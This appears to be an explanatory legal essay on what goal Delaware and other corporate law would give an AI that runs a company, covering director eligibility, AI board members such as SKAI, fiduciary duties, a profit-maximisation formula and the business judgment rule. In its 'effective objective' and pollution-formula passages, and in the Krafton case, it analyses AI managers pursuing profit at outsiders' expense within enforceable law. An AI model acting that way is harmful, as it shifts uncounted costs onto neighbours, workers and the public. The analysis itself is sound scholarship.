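# What Goal Corporate Law Would Give an AI That Runs a Company

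## How is a company managed, and could an AI hold the job today?

Corporate law determines how people set up companies, who runs them, and whose interests the people in charge must serve. Legislators and judges developed these rules with human managers in mind. AI systems now do part of the work of boards and chief executives, and a few firms have begun trying to hand them the whole job. The question of what goal the law would set for an AI manager has therefore become a practical one.

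### The company and the people who run it

A company is a legal person. Clerky's *Core Concepts*, a handbook for company founders, calls humans natural persons and says they can create other legal persons, which hold rights and obligations separate from those of their owners. A company can own a factory, borrow money and go to court in its own name. Its owners usually have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested, but the company's creditors ordinarily cannot take their houses or savings. If the company owes more than it has, the unpaid creditors bear the loss, and these can include people the company has injured.

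Shareholders own the company. They supply capital and receive what remains after the company has paid everyone else. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) calls it a "cardinal precept" of Delaware law that the directors, not the shareholders, manage the company. Shareholders' main power is over who sits on the board. They elect the directors, and under § 141(k) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove any director, with or without a reason. Shareholders also vote on some major transactions, such as mergers.

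The board of directors sets long-term plans and hires and fires the officers (the chief executive and other senior executives). In a large company, the officers make most day-to-day decisions and the board supervises them. Founders create the company by filing a charter, called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware, with the state. A charter can limit the company to a narrow purpose or rearrange these powers, though most permit any lawful business.

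Directors and officers control other people's money, and they have a fiduciary duty to use that power carefully and for the benefit of the company and its shareholders. The duty has two main parts. Under the duty of care, directors must learn the facts that matter to a decision and examine critically what their executives tell them. Under the duty of loyalty, they must act in good faith for the company and keep their own interests out of their decisions.

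Courts rarely second-guess directors' business decisions. The business judgment rule presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and for the company's benefit. Unless a challenger rebuts that presumption, a court will not ask whether the decision was wise, even if it went badly. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's official introduction to its corporate law, describes the rule as the centrepiece of that law.

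Founders of an American company can choose which state to incorporate in, and that state's law governs relations among shareholders, directors and officers wherever the company does business. According to Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*, about two-thirds of publicly traded US companies, and more than 60% of the Fortune 500, have incorporated in Delaware. Those figures are some years old, but Delaware law is still the natural place to look for the rules that an AI manager of a large American company would face.

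### Who may legally manage

Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code provides that a board has one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person," so neither an AI system nor another company can be a director.

Section 142, which covers officers, does not say that they must be natural persons. The bylaws or the board determine officers' titles and duties and how they are chosen. Some of the wording suggests that the drafters pictured a human being, since one "person" may hold several offices and an office may fall vacant by "death", but neither word prohibits a non-human officer. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee, 2024) takes the stricter view that existing law requires corporate managers in general to be natural persons.

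The disagreement matters less than it seems, because an AI system has no legal personality. It cannot hold an office, owe a duty, own property or pay damages, so a board that resolved to appoint one as chief executive would give it only a title. Section 142 does not, however, forbid a human officer from following the software's decision on every matter, though the officer would still owe the duties of the office.

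Section 141(a) lets the charter transfer the board's powers to some other "person or persons" without repeating the word "natural", so a lawyer might argue that a charter could put another company in the board's place. That argument would not help an AI system in its own right, because it is not a person of any kind.

Other countries have similar rules. In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. Germany's Stock Corporation Act allows only natural persons with full legal capacity to sit on a company's management board. In Australia, only an individual aged at least 18 may become a director. In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, concludes that Australian directors also have no power to delegate to an AI, because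 they may delegate only to a committee, a fellow director, an employee or "any other person", and an AI is none of these. Bell leaves open what happens when directors delegate to an employee who then lets an AI do the task, which may in substance be delegating to an AI.

The rules are looser for the limited liability company (LLC), which protects its owners from the business's debts, as a corporation does, but does not need a board. Its owners, called members, manage it themselves unless their contract, the operating agreement, names a manager. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, a manager is a "person", a term that includes partnerships, trusts, corporations, other LLCs and "any other individual or entity", so one company may manage another. The definition does not mention AI. "Entity" is a poor fit for an AI system, which the law treats only as somebody's property,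 though someone could try to argue that it qualifies.

An LLC can still come very close to having an AI as its manager. Under § 18-407 of the *Limited Liability Company Act*, a manager may delegate any or all of its powers to other persons, and the delegation is irrevocable if it says so, unless the operating agreement provides otherwise. The Act's declared policy, in § 18-1101, is to give "maximum effect" to freedom of contract. The members of an LLC could name a second LLC as its manager, and bind that second company by its own operating agreement to carry out whatever an AI system decides. Every office would then have a lawful holder, but no human would make the business decisions. It is less certain that a court would respect the whole structure if something went wrong, and a human must still sign for the bank account.

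Rhee thinks this split between corporations and other firms is a sensible line for the future. Rhee favours giving AI systems legal personality so that they can manage firms, but only private, noncorporate ones, arguing that corporations are more consequential and can do more harm to outsiders.

### Three arrangements, and how far each exists

People use the phrase "AI in the boardroom" for at least three different arrangements. An AI may advise human managers, who make the decisions. It may make the executive decisions itself, while a human board or human owners keep the legal responsibility and the power to stop it. Or the law may recognise the AI as the manager. The term "AI manager" covers any AI that makes a company's executive decisions, whether or not the law recognises it as holding an office, but not one that only advises.

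Company leaders already routinely use AI for advice. Bell cites a March 2025 survey by the UK's Institute of Directors in which 62.5% of business leaders used AI in their work, about half of them only sometimes. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest firms on the London exchange, to acknowledge an AI agent that supports its board. Executives and directors reportedly use it to plan agendas, analyse material before meetings and check for bias. Other boards ask an AI to play an activist investor or to argue against every proposed acquisition.

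Birchall also reports a survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, in which 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make. Board Intelligence, which ran the survey, sells AI software to boards and built the Lloyds agent, so the respondents were probably keener on AI than most directors and executives. Even so, the company's chief executive, Pippa Begg, called giving an AI a formal vote "a dangerous leap".

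Taking an AI's advice can come close to letting it make the decision. Bell recounts *Fortis Advisors v Krafton*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in 2026. Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher, had bought a studio under an agreement that could oblige it to pay a further $250 million, and its chief executive came to regard this as a bad deal. The company's lawyers warned that dismissing key employees would not end the obligation and would invite a lawsuit. The chief executive turned to ChatGPT, followed almost all of its recommendations, and later deleted the chat logs. The court found that Krafton had breached the agreement by dismissing the employees without valid cause and by improperly seizing control of the studio's operations. ChatGPT held no position at Krafton, but it produced most of the plan for achieving the chief executive's aim, and the company was held liable.

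AI that decides under human control exists so far in experiments and in a few announcements that are hard to assess. An AI agent runs the shop Andon Market. Skyfall AI, a start-up that launched publicly in July 2026, is preparing a larger attempt. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that Skyfall plans to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and give its AI control of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. It aims to double the business's revenue within six months. Humans will keep only the legal and regulatory tasks, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up banking and filing taxes, which are little more than what the law reserves to persons. As of July this was a plan, and it is not yet evidence that the approach works.

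Older claims deserve more caution. NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese gaming company, announced in August 2022 that an AI-powered "virtual humanoid robot" named Tang Yu had become rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. Bell lists Tang Yu among examples that are "perhaps hyperbolic or attention seeking", along with Vital, an algorithm that a Hong Kong venture capital firm said it had put on its board in 2014. Vital in fact had only observer rights and no vote.

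The closest thing to an AI with a recognised board seat is in Kazakhstan. On 26 September 2025 the country's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, whose only shareholder is the government, added an AI system called SKAI to its board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a digital independent director with voting rights, which analyses internal and external regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. According to *Board of Directors and its Committees* in the fund's annual report, SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings for which it was eligible that year. Birchall quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting.

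The legal force of those votes is doubtful. Kazakhstan's law on joint stock companies allows only natural persons on a board, as Ospanov (2025) points out in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*. The fund answered critics by citing the special statute that governs it, under which the sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov replies that this provision doesn't address who is eligible to be elected. Humans must also upload SKAI's papers, configure its participation and sign its ballots when the board votes in writing. A court could treat this as delegation, which the joint stock companies law forbids to directors. Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law. SKAI has kept its seat, and a 2026 listing document, HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, describes it as an additional member "on a pilot basis".

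SKAI would also have only one vote on a board that the prime minister chairs, so it would not be running the fund even if that vote were valid. A recruiter of directors told Birchall that other boards have given a bot a seat and a vote, but called the practice "very uncommon". The law does not yet clearly recognise an AI as a company's manager, though bills in Delaware and Argentina would change that.

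### The effective objective

The goal that the law gives a manager can mean either of two standards, which Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* contrasts. The standard of conduct is what the law tells the manager to do. The standard of review, which is usually laxer, is the test that a court applies when someone claims that a director fell short.

The duty of care sets a higher standard for how directors should act than courts apply when deciding whether they are liable. Directors should act with reasonable diligence, which includes reading the papers critically and seeking expert advice when needed. In a lawsuit, however, a Delaware court will typically hold a director liable only for gross negligence, which State of Delaware describes as a drastic departure from what one would expect of a careful fiduciary. Even a grossly negligent director may owe nothing, because § 102(b)(7)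 of the corporate statute allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for breaches of care.

Most human directors do more than the law can force them to do. They may take pride in the work, dislike harming people, or worry about what colleagues will say. These motives come from outside the law, and an AI manager might not share them. A manager's effective objective is the goal it would pursue if its only motives were to follow its instructions and the law that can be enforced against it. For a manager with only those motives, the duty of care would add to its instructions only what a court was likely to enforce.

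The definition of the effective objective includes instructions, so owners who told an AI manager to protect the company's workers, and meant it, would change the objective even if the law stayed the same. The effective objective is meant for assessing the law and is a poor predictor of what any particular AI will do. An AI system also has dispositions from its training, some perhaps more scrupulous than the law demands and others less, and these can make its conduct differ from the effective objective.

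## What goal does fiduciary duty set for managers?

Delaware's corporate statute puts the board in charge of a company but does not set the board's goal. Judges have set that goal case by case, through the standard of conduct. An AI manager that followed the law would have to get its goal from these court opinions, unless the company's charter set a different one.

The Delaware Court of Chancery stated in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (2013) that directors must try, in good faith and on an informed basis, to maximise the company's value for its residual claimants, not for people with only contractual claims against it. In a solvent company, the residual claimants are the shareholders. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, gives the example of a company worth $100 that owes its creditors $70, which leaves $30 for the shareholders. If the company's value rises to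 $110, the creditors still get $70 and the shareholders get $40.

Directors may serve the interests of workers, customers and neighbours only as a means to long-run profit. The Delaware Court of Chancery explained in *Trados* that directors may pay higher wages or give to charity because such spending can produce greater profits in the long run.

### From Dodge to McRitchie

The best-known statement of this goal comes from a much older Michigan case. By 1916 the Ford Motor Company was earning far more than it paid out. Henry Ford, who controlled it, had decided to pay no special dividends for the time being, to charge $360 for cars that could have sold for $440, and to spend heavily on a smelter and a larger factory. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. Ford said his ambition was "to employ still more men" and to help them build up their lives and homes. The judges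 had the impression that he thought the company had made too much money.

In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court gave the Dodge brothers half of what they wanted. It said that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not change it. A company could build a hospital for its employees, but it could not adopt a general plan to benefit mankind at the shareholders' expense. The court upheld an order to pay a special dividend of about $19 million, reasoning that the company could have paid the entire cost of its expansion, about $24 million, at once and still had nearly $30 million in cash and bonds.

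The court refused, however, to stop the expansion. It said that "the judges are not business experts" and that nobody could be certain how a larger business would do in the long run. Directors also kept their discretion over prices, wages and working hours. Ford had to pay the dividend but could continue most of the policy he had defended in philanthropic terms. Rhee (2023) describes the famous passage about profit as something the court "gratuitously remarked", but Delaware judges still draw the same distinction between the end, which the law fixes, and the means, which it leaves to directors.

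In *Unocal* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed directors resisting a hostile bid to consider the effect on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the wider community. It later explained the limits of that permission in *Revlon*. Revlon, a cosmetics company, had tried to fend off a bid from Pantry Pride by giving its shareholders notes (a form of company debt) in exchange for some of their shares. The notes then lost value. Pantry Pride raised its offer to $56.25 a share and promised to top any rival, but the board agreed to sell to the private equity firm Forstmann Little for $57.25, partly because Forstmann would support the price of the notes.

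The court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. It said a board may look after other groups if there are "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". A company that intends to stay in business, for example, might treat its lenders well so that it can borrow cheaply later. Once the Revlon board had decided to sell for cash, the shareholders would no longer gain from such future benefits, and the directors' task was to get them the best price. The directors could not favour the noteholders as lenders even though, as Laster points out, many of them were probably shareholders too, since Revlon had issued the notes to its own shareholders only weeks before.

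A dispute over Craigslist, the classified advertising website, tested whether the people who control a company could openly reject the goal. Craigslist's two controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, ran it largely as a free public service. eBay bought a 28.4% stake in 2004 and later started a competing site. Newmark and Buckmaster responded with a rights plan, which makes it prohibitively expensive for anyone to build up a large shareholding. They argued that the plan would protect the site's public-service culture from commercially minded owners after their deaths.

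In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the plan. The judge admired Newmark and Buckmaster's wish to serve communities, but held that because they had chosen a for-profit form and taken eBay's money, they had to promote the company's value for its shareholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," the judge wrote. *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, notes that the court also cancelled an issue of shares but upheld a change to director elections that kept eBay from choosing a director on its own.

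The decision did not require craigslist to start charging for its advertisements. The court said that it would not ordinarily question a rational judgment that generosity to employees, or a particular corporate culture, eventually helps shareholders. It also said that nobody would have objected if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only shareholders affected. But they had a minority investor, and they made no serious attempt to show that their policy would ever benefit that investor.

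*Trados* concerned a conflict between two kinds of shareholder. Venture capital funds held preferred stock in Trados, a software company. This stock entitled them to a fixed sum before the ordinary (common) shareholders received anything. The board sold the company for about $60 million. Managers received bonuses from the proceeds, the preferred shareholders received the rest, and the common shareholders received nothing. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that where the two groups' interests conflict, directors should generally put the common shareholders first, because the preferred shareholders' special rights are contractual, like a lender's. The directors still won because the court found that the common shares had been worthless before the sale, so it was fair that their owners received nothing.

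The opinion also rejects a proposal by some scholars that directors should maximise the combined value of the common and preferred stock. The judge asked why, if the duty included preferred shareholders' contractual rights, it should leave out those of creditors, employees and pensioners. Each addition would give directors another value to estimate and make it harder to hold them to account.

*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024) dealt with the more ambitious idea that directors should also look after their shareholders' other investments. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, alleged that the company had increased its profits by keeping users engaged in ways that harmed their mental health, public debate and the wider economy. Most of Meta's public shareholders are institutions that own shares in many companies. If Meta gains $1 billion by imposing $3 billion in costs on other companies in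 their portfolios, these investors may lose overall. McRitchie argued that directors' duty to shareholders therefore requires them to take such losses into account.

Laster, the judge who had also decided *Trados*, dismissed the claim. In the usual Delaware formula, directors owe duties to the corporation and "its" stockholders, which means people in their capacity as investors in that one company. Decisions such as *Revlon* depended on this point, but no earlier Delaware decision had stated it outright, because it had seemed too basic to mention. A shareholder who also lends to the company, works for it or owns its competitors cannot demand that directors look after those other interests.

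In the opinion, Laster calls externalities a "serious concern" but considers corporate law a poor tool for dealing with them. Companies that disliked stricter duties in Delaware could incorporate in another state. A duty to diversified investors also would not always help the public. Laster cites the legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who observe that investors with stakes in several competing firms could profit if all the firms cut production and raised prices.

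Directors may still take wider harm into account. Laster notes that a company that becomes a pariah will struggle to create lasting value for its own shareholders. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) finds the result unsurprising but objects that the opinion's broad phrasing casts doubt on boards' equally established freedom to reduce externalities if they choose. Even on that more generous reading, the law allows managers to reduce externalities but does not require them to.

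### What the American Law Institute's drafters wrote

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law often influence courts, has twice tried to state the goal. Section 2.01 of its *Principles of Corporate Governance* (1994) says that a corporation should conduct its business "with a view to enhancing corporate profit and shareholder gain". It adds three qualifications that apply even when they reduce profit. The corporation must obey the law to the same extent as a natural person. It may consider ethical principles that people reasonably regard as appropriate to responsible business. It may also devote a reasonable amount of its resources to public welfare, humanitarian, educational and philanthropic purposes.

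In 2022, the American Law Institute's members approved a new § 2.01 for the *Restatement of the Law, Corporate Governance*. Under it, a corporation's objective is now to enhance its economic value within the boundaries of the law. In states with no statute on the matter, such as Delaware, the corporation does this for the benefit of its shareholders. In doing so, it may consider employees, suppliers, customers, the community, the environment and ethics. A separate clause still permits reasonable philanthropy, whether or not it increases the corporation's economic value.

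Ethics has a weaker place in the *Restatement* than in the 1994 text. The 1994 text let a company act ethically even if that reduced its profit. The *Restatement* lets a company consider ethics, among other things, while it pursues economic value. The difference would matter to a manager who wanted permission to act on scruples. Both versions say "may", so neither requires a manager to give ethics any weight beyond what the law demands.

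### The goal as a formula

The Delaware goal can be written as a constrained maximisation:

**Choose *a* to maximise *S(a)*, subject to *a* ∈ *L* and *a* ∈ *C*.**

Here *a* is a decision, and *S(a)* is the long-term value the manager expects the company's shares to have if the company makes that decision. *L* is the set of lawful decisions, and *C* is the set the company's charter allows. Delaware treats the law as a limit on what managers may do, so they may not choose to break it and accept the penalty.

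Harm to outsiders has no separate place in the formula. It counts only so far as it comes back to the company, through lawsuits, lost customers, resentful employees or new regulation. To make this visible, *S* can be split into two parts:

***S(a)* = *G(a)* − *r* × *X(a)***

*G(a)* is what the shares would be worth if the harm had no consequences for the company. *X(a)* is the decision's cost to outsiders, and *r* is the fraction of that cost that returns to the company.

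Suppose a factory could save $1 million by switching to a dirtier but lawful process that would do $5 million of damage to its neighbours. If the neighbours could recover only a tenth of their losses in court, the company would pay them $500,000 and keep $500,000 as profit. The formula favours the switch, even though it would leave the company and its neighbours $4 million worse off overall. Lawmakers can change the result by banning the process, which takes it out of *L*, or by making the company pay for more of the damage, which raises *r*. McRitchie in effect wanted the court to add the shareholders' other investments to *S*.

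### What the formula leaves open

A manager could not apply the formula without making several further choices, including how to compare money now with money later. Delaware directors must aim at long-term value, because a corporation by default lasts forever and shareholders cannot ordinarily demand their capital back. But the courts set no fixed horizon, and a quick sale is sometimes the best way to achieve long-term value. Laster quotes an earlier opinion on the proverbial buggy-whip maker, whose directors would have acted loyally by selling the business before cars became popular.

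Courts also don't prescribe a discount rate, the annual percentage by which a manager marks down future money. A loss of $100 thirty years from now counts as about $55 today at a 2% rate and about $10 at 8%. A manager using the higher rate would give much less weight to the risk that a product will injure people decades later.

The courts also leave open how much risk managers should take. Suppose a company can choose between a certain gain of $50 million and an even chance of $110 million or nothing. The gamble is worth more on average. An investment fund with a small part of its money in the company would probably prefer it, while a founder with a fortune tied up in the company might not. In *Joy v. North* (1982), a federal appeals court observed that the riskier option may well be best for diversified shareholders, since their gains on some shares will offset losses on others. The court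 treated this as a reason for judges to be lenient with directors whose gambles failed, but did not require directors to gamble. The legal scholar Richard Booth argues that even diversified investors prefer managers to be more cautious than they would be if they simply maximized the average outcome.

Shareholders also want different things, and directors need not follow the majority. Laster describes *Airgas*, where a board rejected a takeover offer partly because short-term traders would have accepted a price that the directors honestly thought too low. The court let the board put the company's long-term value first. Strictly speaking, in Laster's account, directors serve the shares, whoever owns them. The manager therefore works for an imaginary investor who cares only about this company's value.

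Even when the beneficiary is clear, the goal may permit opposite decisions. In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), a company was about to sell a business in a deal worth roughly $700 a share. Before the deal closed, the board used a contractual right to buy back retired executives' shares for $162.46 each, which left $60 million more for the other shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the retirees' claim. Laster adds that the directors could also have let the retirees keep their shares if the directors believed that treating retirees well would lead current employees to work harder and stay longer.

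Human directors use their judgment to choose a time horizon and decide how much risk to take, often without stating their assumptions. An AI manager would have to make these choices too, and if its instructions did not cover them, its decisions would depend on whatever assumptions it had acquired in training.

### Is shareholder value really the law?

Many scholars deny that directors have any general duty to maximise shareholder value. Lynn Stout, a professor of corporate law, argued this most fully in *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (2008) and *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012). Stout regarded *Dodge* as weak authority because it was an old Michigan case about how a controlling shareholder treated minority shareholders, and the court did not need to rule on the purpose of all corporations. *Revlon* applies only when shareholders are about to lose their stake in the company's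 future. State statutes do not mention profit maximisation, and most charters allow any lawful business. Outside a few special situations, the business judgment rule protects directors who spend money on workers or the community, and Stout thought it odd to call something a duty when courts would almost never enforce it.

Stout also disputed the economic reasons for the supposed duty. Shareholders own shares, not the company, and they have no right to its profits until the board declares a dividend. In a healthy company, other people also gain or lose with its fortunes, since the board can spend a surplus on wages or better products. Shareholders differ in how long they plan to hold their shares, what else they own, and how much they care about other people. Stout argued that a manager who maximises the share price favours the most short-sighted and selfish shareholders.

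In *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999), Margaret Blair and Stout had already offered a different account of what boards are for. A business needs several groups to commit resources they cannot easily take elsewhere. Investors put up money, an engineer spends years learning a system no other company uses, and a supplier builds a specialised plant. No contract can settle in advance how to divide everything they will produce together. If one group controlled the company, it could take an unfair share once the others had committed their resources. The others would foresee this and commit less. Blair and Stout therefore argue that all the groups do better by handing control to a board that none of them commands. The board's job is to keep the team together and divide the gains among its members. This would help explain why shareholders ordinarily cannot give directors orders or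 force them to pay a dividend.

The theory competes with the view that managers are the investors' agents, which the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling made influential in 1976. On that view, the central problem of corporate law is how to stop managers from serving themselves at investors' expense. Hill (2024), in *Hidden Fallacies in the Agency Theory of the Corporation*, argues that focusing on this problem has distracted attention from the economic power of large companies and the harm they do to outsiders. Hill's criticism is more about what the law should be than about what Delaware judges have held.

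Supporters of the broader reading also cite *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), in which the US Supreme Court allowed family-owned companies to refuse, on religious grounds, to pay for certain contraceptives in their employees' health insurance. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that modern corporate law does not require for-profit corporations "to pursue profit at the expense of everything else". However, the case concerned a federal statute on religious freedom, and the owners agreed with one another. Alito was describing what companies may do with their owners' approval. The Delaware court made a similar point when it remarked that no one would have objected if Newmark and Buckmaster had been craigslist's only shareholders.

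Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, replied to Stout's side in *The Dangers of Denial* (2015). Laster quotes its central claim that, within the limits of their discretion, directors must treat stockholder welfare as their only end and may consider other interests only as a means to it. On this view, Stout confused the freedom courts give directors with the purpose of that freedom. Strine also stressed that, under the statute, shareholders elect the board and can sue it, while workers and neighbours can do neither. People who tell the public that boards are already free to serve everyone may weaken the case for laws that would protect workers, consumers and the environment.

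Strine has since become more sympathetic to reformers. In a 2021 article that Laster discusses, Strine argued that companies had used their political influence to weaken outside regulation, so it was natural for people to seek changes in corporate law. He still agreed that existing Delaware law directs boards to serve their own company's shareholders.

Strine has the better argument about what Delaware law says. Stout could explain away *Dodge* and *Revlon*, but *eBay* concerned a company that was not for sale, and *Trados* and *McRitchie* state the goal in general terms. Stout's point about discretion is still a strong description of what human directors can do, but it would help less with an AI manager. A law that merely permits a board to care about workers gives a manager that doesn't care about them no reason to start. So even on Stout's reading, the broader goal would have to come from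 the manager's instructions or its own dispositions.

### Where the law sets a different goal

British law also puts shareholders first, but it requires directors to consider other interests. Under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, a director must act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members (shareholders) as a whole. The director must also "have regard" to the long-term consequences of decisions, employees, relationships with suppliers and customers, the community and environment, the company's reputation, and fairness between members. British lawyers call this approach "enlightened shareholder value".

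In the formula, section 172 still requires directors to maximise *S*, but adds a duty about how they reach decisions. A director who considers the employees and then closes their factory has complied if the director honestly believes that closure is best for the members. An AI system could work through section 172's list of factors before every decision with almost no effort and still make mostly the same choices.

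More than thirty US states have constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, customers, suppliers, creditors and local communities. Pennsylvania passed the first in 1983, and others followed as legislators tried to help local companies resist takeovers. Most of these statutes allow directors to consider such groups without requiring them to, and give the groups no right to sue. Pennsylvania's goes further than most because it doesn't require directors to treat any one group's interests, including the shareholders', as dominant. A manager there could replace *S* with a weighted sum of several groups' interests, but the statute does not specify the weights. Delaware has no constituency statute, but it offers the public benefit corporation as a separate corporate form.

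German law departs further from the Delaware goal. The Stock Corporation Act makes the management board responsible for running the company and does not require it to maximise returns to shareholders. Under the prevailing interpretation, the board must pursue the interests of the enterprise, which include those of its shareholders, its workforce and the public. A minority of German scholars think shareholders should come first.

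German law also gives workers some power to defend their place in that balance. In companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany, workers' representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and can dismiss the management board. The chair has a tie-breaking vote, and the shareholders' side can choose the chair if the two sides disagree. An AI system that took over the management board's decisions would therefore answer partly to workers' representatives, who would have some reason to notice if it neglected the workforce.

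The goal can also shift when a company is close to insolvency. Suppose a company has assets worth $60 million and debts of $70 million. If it closes, the shareholders get nothing. Its manager could stake the assets on a project with a one-in-four chance of making them worth $120 million and a three-in-four chance of leaving only $20 million. On average, the project would reduce the company's value from $60 million to $45 million. The shareholders would still want to try it, because they would gain $50 million if it succeeded and lose nothing if it failed. But the average value of the creditors' claims would fall from $60 million to $32.5 million.

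In *Gheewalla* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a solvent company, even a barely solvent one, serve the company for the benefit of its shareholders. Once the company is insolvent, creditors join the residual claimants and may sue directors on the company's behalf for harm to it. Directors still owe no duty to the creditors themselves, so creditors cannot sue for breach of one. A manager in Delaware should therefore judge the gamble by its effect on the value of the whole company, not by what the shareholders alone could win, and that effect counts against taking it.

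The UK Supreme Court gave creditors' interests more direct weight in *BTI v Sequana* (2022). A solvent company had paid its parent a €135 million dividend while facing a cleanup bill of uncertain size for river pollution in the United States. The company became insolvent almost ten years later. The court held that directors must consider creditors' interests when the company is insolvent or on the verge of insolvency, or when insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. Those interests carry more weight as the company's position worsens, and they become paramount once insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable. A real but more distant risk of insolvency does not trigger this duty, so the claim that the directors had breached it failed.

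## How much of that goal do courts enforce, and would they defer to a machine?

Shareholders who think directors have strayed from this goal can sue them, usually on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. Courts rarely consider whether the directors' decision was a good one, because the business judgment rule usually ends the case first.

### What a challenger must prove

The Delaware Supreme Court stated the business judgment rule in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984). To overcome the rule's presumption in the directors' favour, a shareholder must usually produce facts showing that most of the directors had a personal stake in the decision, that they were grossly negligent in gathering information, or that they acted in bad faith.

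If the shareholder can't rebut the presumption, the judge upholds any decision that has a rational business purpose. If the shareholder does rebut it, the directors must prove that the transaction was entirely fair to the company, in both the bargaining and the price. Stradley Ronon's *Delaware Supreme Court Ruling Upholds Constitutionality of Increased Protections for Controlling Stockholder* describes entire fairness as Delaware's most exacting standard of review and the business judgment rule as its most deferential, so whether the shareholder rebuts the presumption often decides the case.

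A lawsuit about baseball shows how little it takes for a purpose to count as rational. In 1966 William Shlensky, who owned two shares in the Chicago Cubs, sued to make the club install lights for night games. The owner, Philip Wrigley, believed baseball was "a daytime sport", according to the Illinois Courts website. Every other major league team played night games, and the Cubs were losing money. Shlensky alleged that Wrigley had admitted he was not interested in whether the club would gain from lights, because he was worried about the neighbourhood.

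An Illinois appeals court dismissed the case in 1968. According to the summary in H2O's *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, the court held that judges will not second-guess a board unless there is fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The judges themselves came up with business reasons for Wrigley's policy: a declining neighbourhood might keep fans away or reduce the value of the stadium. They did not require proof that Wrigley had acted for those reasons, or decide whether the reasons were sound.

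Directors can lose the presumption without being dishonest, as the Delaware Supreme Court showed in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar leasing company Trans Union, told the board at a hastily called meeting that he had found a buyer at $55 a share. The directors approved the sale after two hours. According to *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*, a law review comment, they relied solely on Van Gorkom's account of the deal. They had no valuation of the company and had not read the merger agreement.

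The $55 price was nearly 50% above what the shares had been trading for, and the directors gained nothing improper from the sale. The court still held them personally liable for gross negligence, because a premium over the market price did not show what the whole company was worth. It did not find that $55 was too low. According to Ross Aronstam & Moritz's *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule*, judges applying the rule generally examine whether independent directors informed themselves and acted rationally, not the merits of the decision.

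Bad faith is harder to prove than carelessness. The Walt Disney Company hired Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995, dismissed him after 14 months and had to pay him about $130 million under his contract. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court explained that bad faith requires more than gross negligence. Directors act in bad faith if they intend to harm the company or consciously disregard their duties, for instance by deliberately pursuing some purpose other than the company's interests, intending to break the law, or failing to act when they know they must.

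The court said the compensation committee would ideally have had a spreadsheet showing what Ovitz could receive in each scenario. The directors won even though the committee had nothing that clear.

A shareholder who cannot rebut the presumption can still allege waste. Waste is an exchange so one-sided that no businessperson of ordinary, sound judgment would think the company had received enough in return. Paying $10 million for nothing is probably waste, but paying that much for a building worth $9 million is not. These claims almost never succeed, because directors can usually point to some benefit to the company.

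### Protection from damages

*Van Gorkom* alarmed directors and their insurers. The Delaware legislature responded in 1986 with § 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code, which lets a charter excuse directors from damages for breaches of care. Vick reports in *Cooking Caremark?* that such clauses have become "ubiquitous". A charter still cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of law or a transaction that gave the director an improper benefit, and it cannot stop a judge from issuing an injunction. If a board repeated Trans Union's two-hour meeting today, a judge might halt the sale, but under the usual clause the directors would owe no damages for their carelessness.

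Officers gained a weaker form of this protection in 2022. A charter can excuse an officer's carelessness when shareholders sue for their own losses, but not when the company sues or a shareholder sues on its behalf. An AI manager would mostly do officers' work, so a human chief executive who let it decide everything and never checked its decisions could face damages that the directors would escape. If a charter instead gave the board's powers to another company, as § 141(a) may allow, it could also excuse that company's carelessness as it can a director's.

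Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, reports from its officers, employees and board committees, or outside experts chosen with reasonable care. The expert must be a "person", so an AI system does not qualify by itself. A director might argue that the AI's output is one of the company's records. Relying on a human officer who checks the AI's analysis and presents it to the board would be safer, and could protect the directors even if the AI did nearly all the work.

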